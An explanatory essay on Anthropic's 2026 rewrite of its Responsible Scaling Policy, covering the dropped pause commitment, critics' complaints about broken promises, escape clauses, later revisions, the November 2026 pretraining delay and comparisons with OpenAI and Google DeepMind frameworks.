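Karnofsky gave examples from inside Anthropic. The old policy helped the company defend its models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. This required many departments to cooperate, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made that easier. The results for security were more mixed, because the focus on preventing model theft may have taken effort away from ordinary improvements that protect against many kinds of attack. For the most demanding safeguards, staff had a strong incentive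 to conclude in their risk assessments that a model had not crossed a threshold, because otherwise the company might have to stop training. Karnofsky did not think that they had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt this pressure.

This is the best argument for the rewrite, because a company that distorts its risk assessments to avoid a pause ends up with neither the pause nor accurate information about the risks. However, the same incentive makes it hard to trust the company's estimates of G and L. A pause would mostly hurt the company, while a catastrophe would mostly hurt the rest of the world, so the company will tend to overestimate the harm of being bound. Karnofsky replied that he did not value business goals for their own sake, and thought that safety rules that impose large burdens for small benefits would provoke a backlash against safety work in general.

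### Broken promises

In a post on the rewrite, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had broken promises that people relied on, and that this made future cooperation harder among companies and with governments. Neither he nor the critics he quoted thought Anthropic had to pause merely because it had said it would. One of them, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. They argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something to the people who relied on it, especially if it should have known it might not keep the promise.

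There was evidence that Anthropic encouraged people to see the promise as firm. When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Such assurances could help Anthropic recruit people worried about AI and answer its critics. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early text and many staff statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be. He said that this reflected poor judgement, including his own.

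The timing strengthens the complaint. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussions of something like the new policy by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change that February. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy in the following months. It had not yet decided to drop the promise, and the board approved the final changes only shortly before publication. But for about a year, outsiders relied on a commitment that the company was seriously considering abandoning.

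Mowshowitz noted that the old policy relied on public anger for enforcement. Karnofsky thought that people had come to treat the policy as sacred, which made mistakes too hard to fix. But a voluntary commitment would have little force if nobody objected when a company withdrew it. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before a dangerous model forced a decision, and suggested that it now describe its plans as things it was "intending" to do.

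Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more positive after studying the new policy. They thought a company that could not build the required safeguards in time could pause and fall behind, keep the promise but use an exception to avoid honoring it, or openly drop the promise and offer something else. They preferred the third option and thought the new Risk Reports and safety roadmap were valuable additions. Losing the pause commitment troubled them less than it did other critics because they had already doubted that Anthropic would carry it out.

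Williams and Freund still worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and some might copy the weaker commitments without adding transparency. Much of the new system also relies on Anthropic to set its own goals and judge its own progress. They thought Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. Karnofsky's argument largely doesn't apply to these suggestions, because a company can promise a board vote without foreseeing the state of AI in 2028.

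### Escape clauses

The 2023 version of Anthropic's old policy allowed the company to relax its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would add little risk in that situation. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

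Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using this exception. Karnofsky feared using it would teach other companies that they could abandon safety rules as soon as they became inconvenient. He also doubted anyone would be alarmed, because Anthropic could not prove that the danger was high. Williams and Freund add that the exception gave the company an incentive to argue that its added risk was small even if it wasn't.

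Anthropic would have answered part of the criticism if it had written better conditions in advance. The 2024 exception covered a rival that ignored a threshold, but not tests that failed to give clear answers or safeguards that took years longer than expected. In 2023, for example, Anthropic could have written that it would reconsider the pause if fewer than two of its main competitors had made a similar promise by the end of 2025. Recruits and critics would have known what the promise depended on, and competitors would have had a reason to make their own before the deadline.

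Such conditions would not have satisfied someone who thinks a company should never build a model that it cannot make safe, whatever its rivals do. A company that wanted to escape its promise might also put less effort into persuading others to join. Some conditions would be as hard to judge as the thresholds were. For example, a rule that applied "if tests prove inconclusive" would need a further rule for what counts as inconclusive. The easiest conditions to use are dates and facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a competitor has published a particular commitment.

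Removing a firm threshold also creates a risk that no escape clause would address. Chris Painter of METR worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A company with a threshold in the wrong place at least has to stop and explain why it is changing the threshold.

### Revisions since February

Anthropic's new policy says that the company will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. It also requires the company to discuss changed and missed goals in its Risk Reports. The pledge addresses the right danger, but "strive" leaves room for exceptions, and outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company dropped a goal because it was hard or because it was no longer useful. When it sets a goal, Anthropic could record the likely reasons for dropping it, which would make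 the pledge easier to check.

Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy itself, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some changes added oversight, such as giving the Trust power to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports, but another change reduced oversight. Anthropic had promised to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, whereas Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) guarantees access for at least 200 employees instead, because the reports may contain highly sensitive information. In the same version, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when no commitment requires it.

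Before 2026, Anthropic disclosed some changes to its commitments more openly than others. When it lengthened its testing interval in 2024, it disclosed that its latest tests had been three days late and that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety buffer. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. The policy's changelog recorded this, but the summary on Anthropic's website mentioned only a new promise to reconsider its thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out the omission after the release of Claude Opus 4.

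Anthropic also narrowed a security standard in May 2025, the same month it first had to apply the standard. The revised version excluded theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that people seeking help with biological weapons were more likely to use a jailbreak than a stolen model. That may be correct, but a company that changes a standard just as it comes into force should expect people to suspect that the standard was too hard to meet. The same change would have been more convincing a year earlier.

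### The November 2026 delay

In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued for slowing the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*). On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the company had voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei also wrote that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes later models more capable.

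In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate of how much time these steps would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence would arrive.

| Step | Median delay, according to Lifland | Delay to superintelligence, according to Gould and Bostock |
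|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait that Amodei proposes for the industry (60–90 days) | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can apply what they learn once training starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The 14-day wait gains more because it applies again to each new model, but in the meantime researchers can keep using the previous model, which is usually only slightly behind. Both sets of estimates come from the same project, so they are not independent, and they assume the wait stays in place throughout the period of rapid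 progress.

The estimate of two to three days measures only how much longer society has to prepare. The security team has at least six more weeks before there is a new model to steal. If it finishes an important protection in that time, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon. This makes it important to know what the team had to finish. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. One reader asked whether the pause might just be a normal gap between training runs. Anthropic could answer such doubts by naming the improvements that must be complete before training starts.

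The delay is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without a binding commitment. In his post on the rewrite, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period when doing so seriously hurt the company. Six weeks is probably too short to meet that test, though Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't.

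Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment rests on a single assumption, and it would mean much more if he named a signpost that would show the assumption was failing.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This last condition is better than anything in Anthropic's 2024 exception because it limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards,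 though it might not limit this much if the other developer had almost none.

In 2026, after testing Astra, OpenAI began revising its rules in the other direction. A revision prompted by a test result is easier to defend than one prompted by competition. Still, OpenAI would have been better prepared if it had written the new requirements before it needed them.

Google DeepMind promised less from the start. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It stated this condition openly, but the condition gave outsiders little to rely on. The company does allow for changing its tests and alert thresholds if progress speeds up. Anthropic's records show what has changed more clearly than such general statements do, because Anthropic keeps old versions online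 and publishes marked-up comparisons for several of them.

### A fair revision record

California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. That is the legal minimum, and a fair record of a change would include more. The table provides such a record for Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite.

| What the record should contain | What Anthropic provided |
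|---|---|
| The promise removed, in plain words | The announcement did not mention the pause, though Karnofsky called the move away from it the biggest change |
| The assumption that failed, and the evidence | A detailed account, especially for biology |
| When the company began to doubt it | Not in the announcement; Karnofsky and Thomas gave dates about a year earlier |
| What replaces the promise | Risk Reports, the roadmap and commitments that depend on competitors |
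| What would bring the promise back | Partly covered by the commitments to delay if Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors are safer |

A company should also say publicly when it is seriously reviewing a commitment. This might weaken the commitment for a few months, but people deciding whether to join the company or support its policies would no longer be relying on something its own staff expected to change.

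Over several years, readers could use such records to check whether a company's revisions mostly go in one direction. A good forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, because anyone who expects to lower a forecast next month should lower it today. Revisions to cautious assumptions, however, can be predictable. A developer that treats ten models as dangerous, when each has a 10% chance of being so, should expect to relax its safeguards for about nine of them. A company that repeatedly loosens its rules is therefore not necessarily acting in bad faith, if each change follows evidence that the danger was smaller than it had assumed. Anthropic had no such evidence in February 2026, when it could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low.
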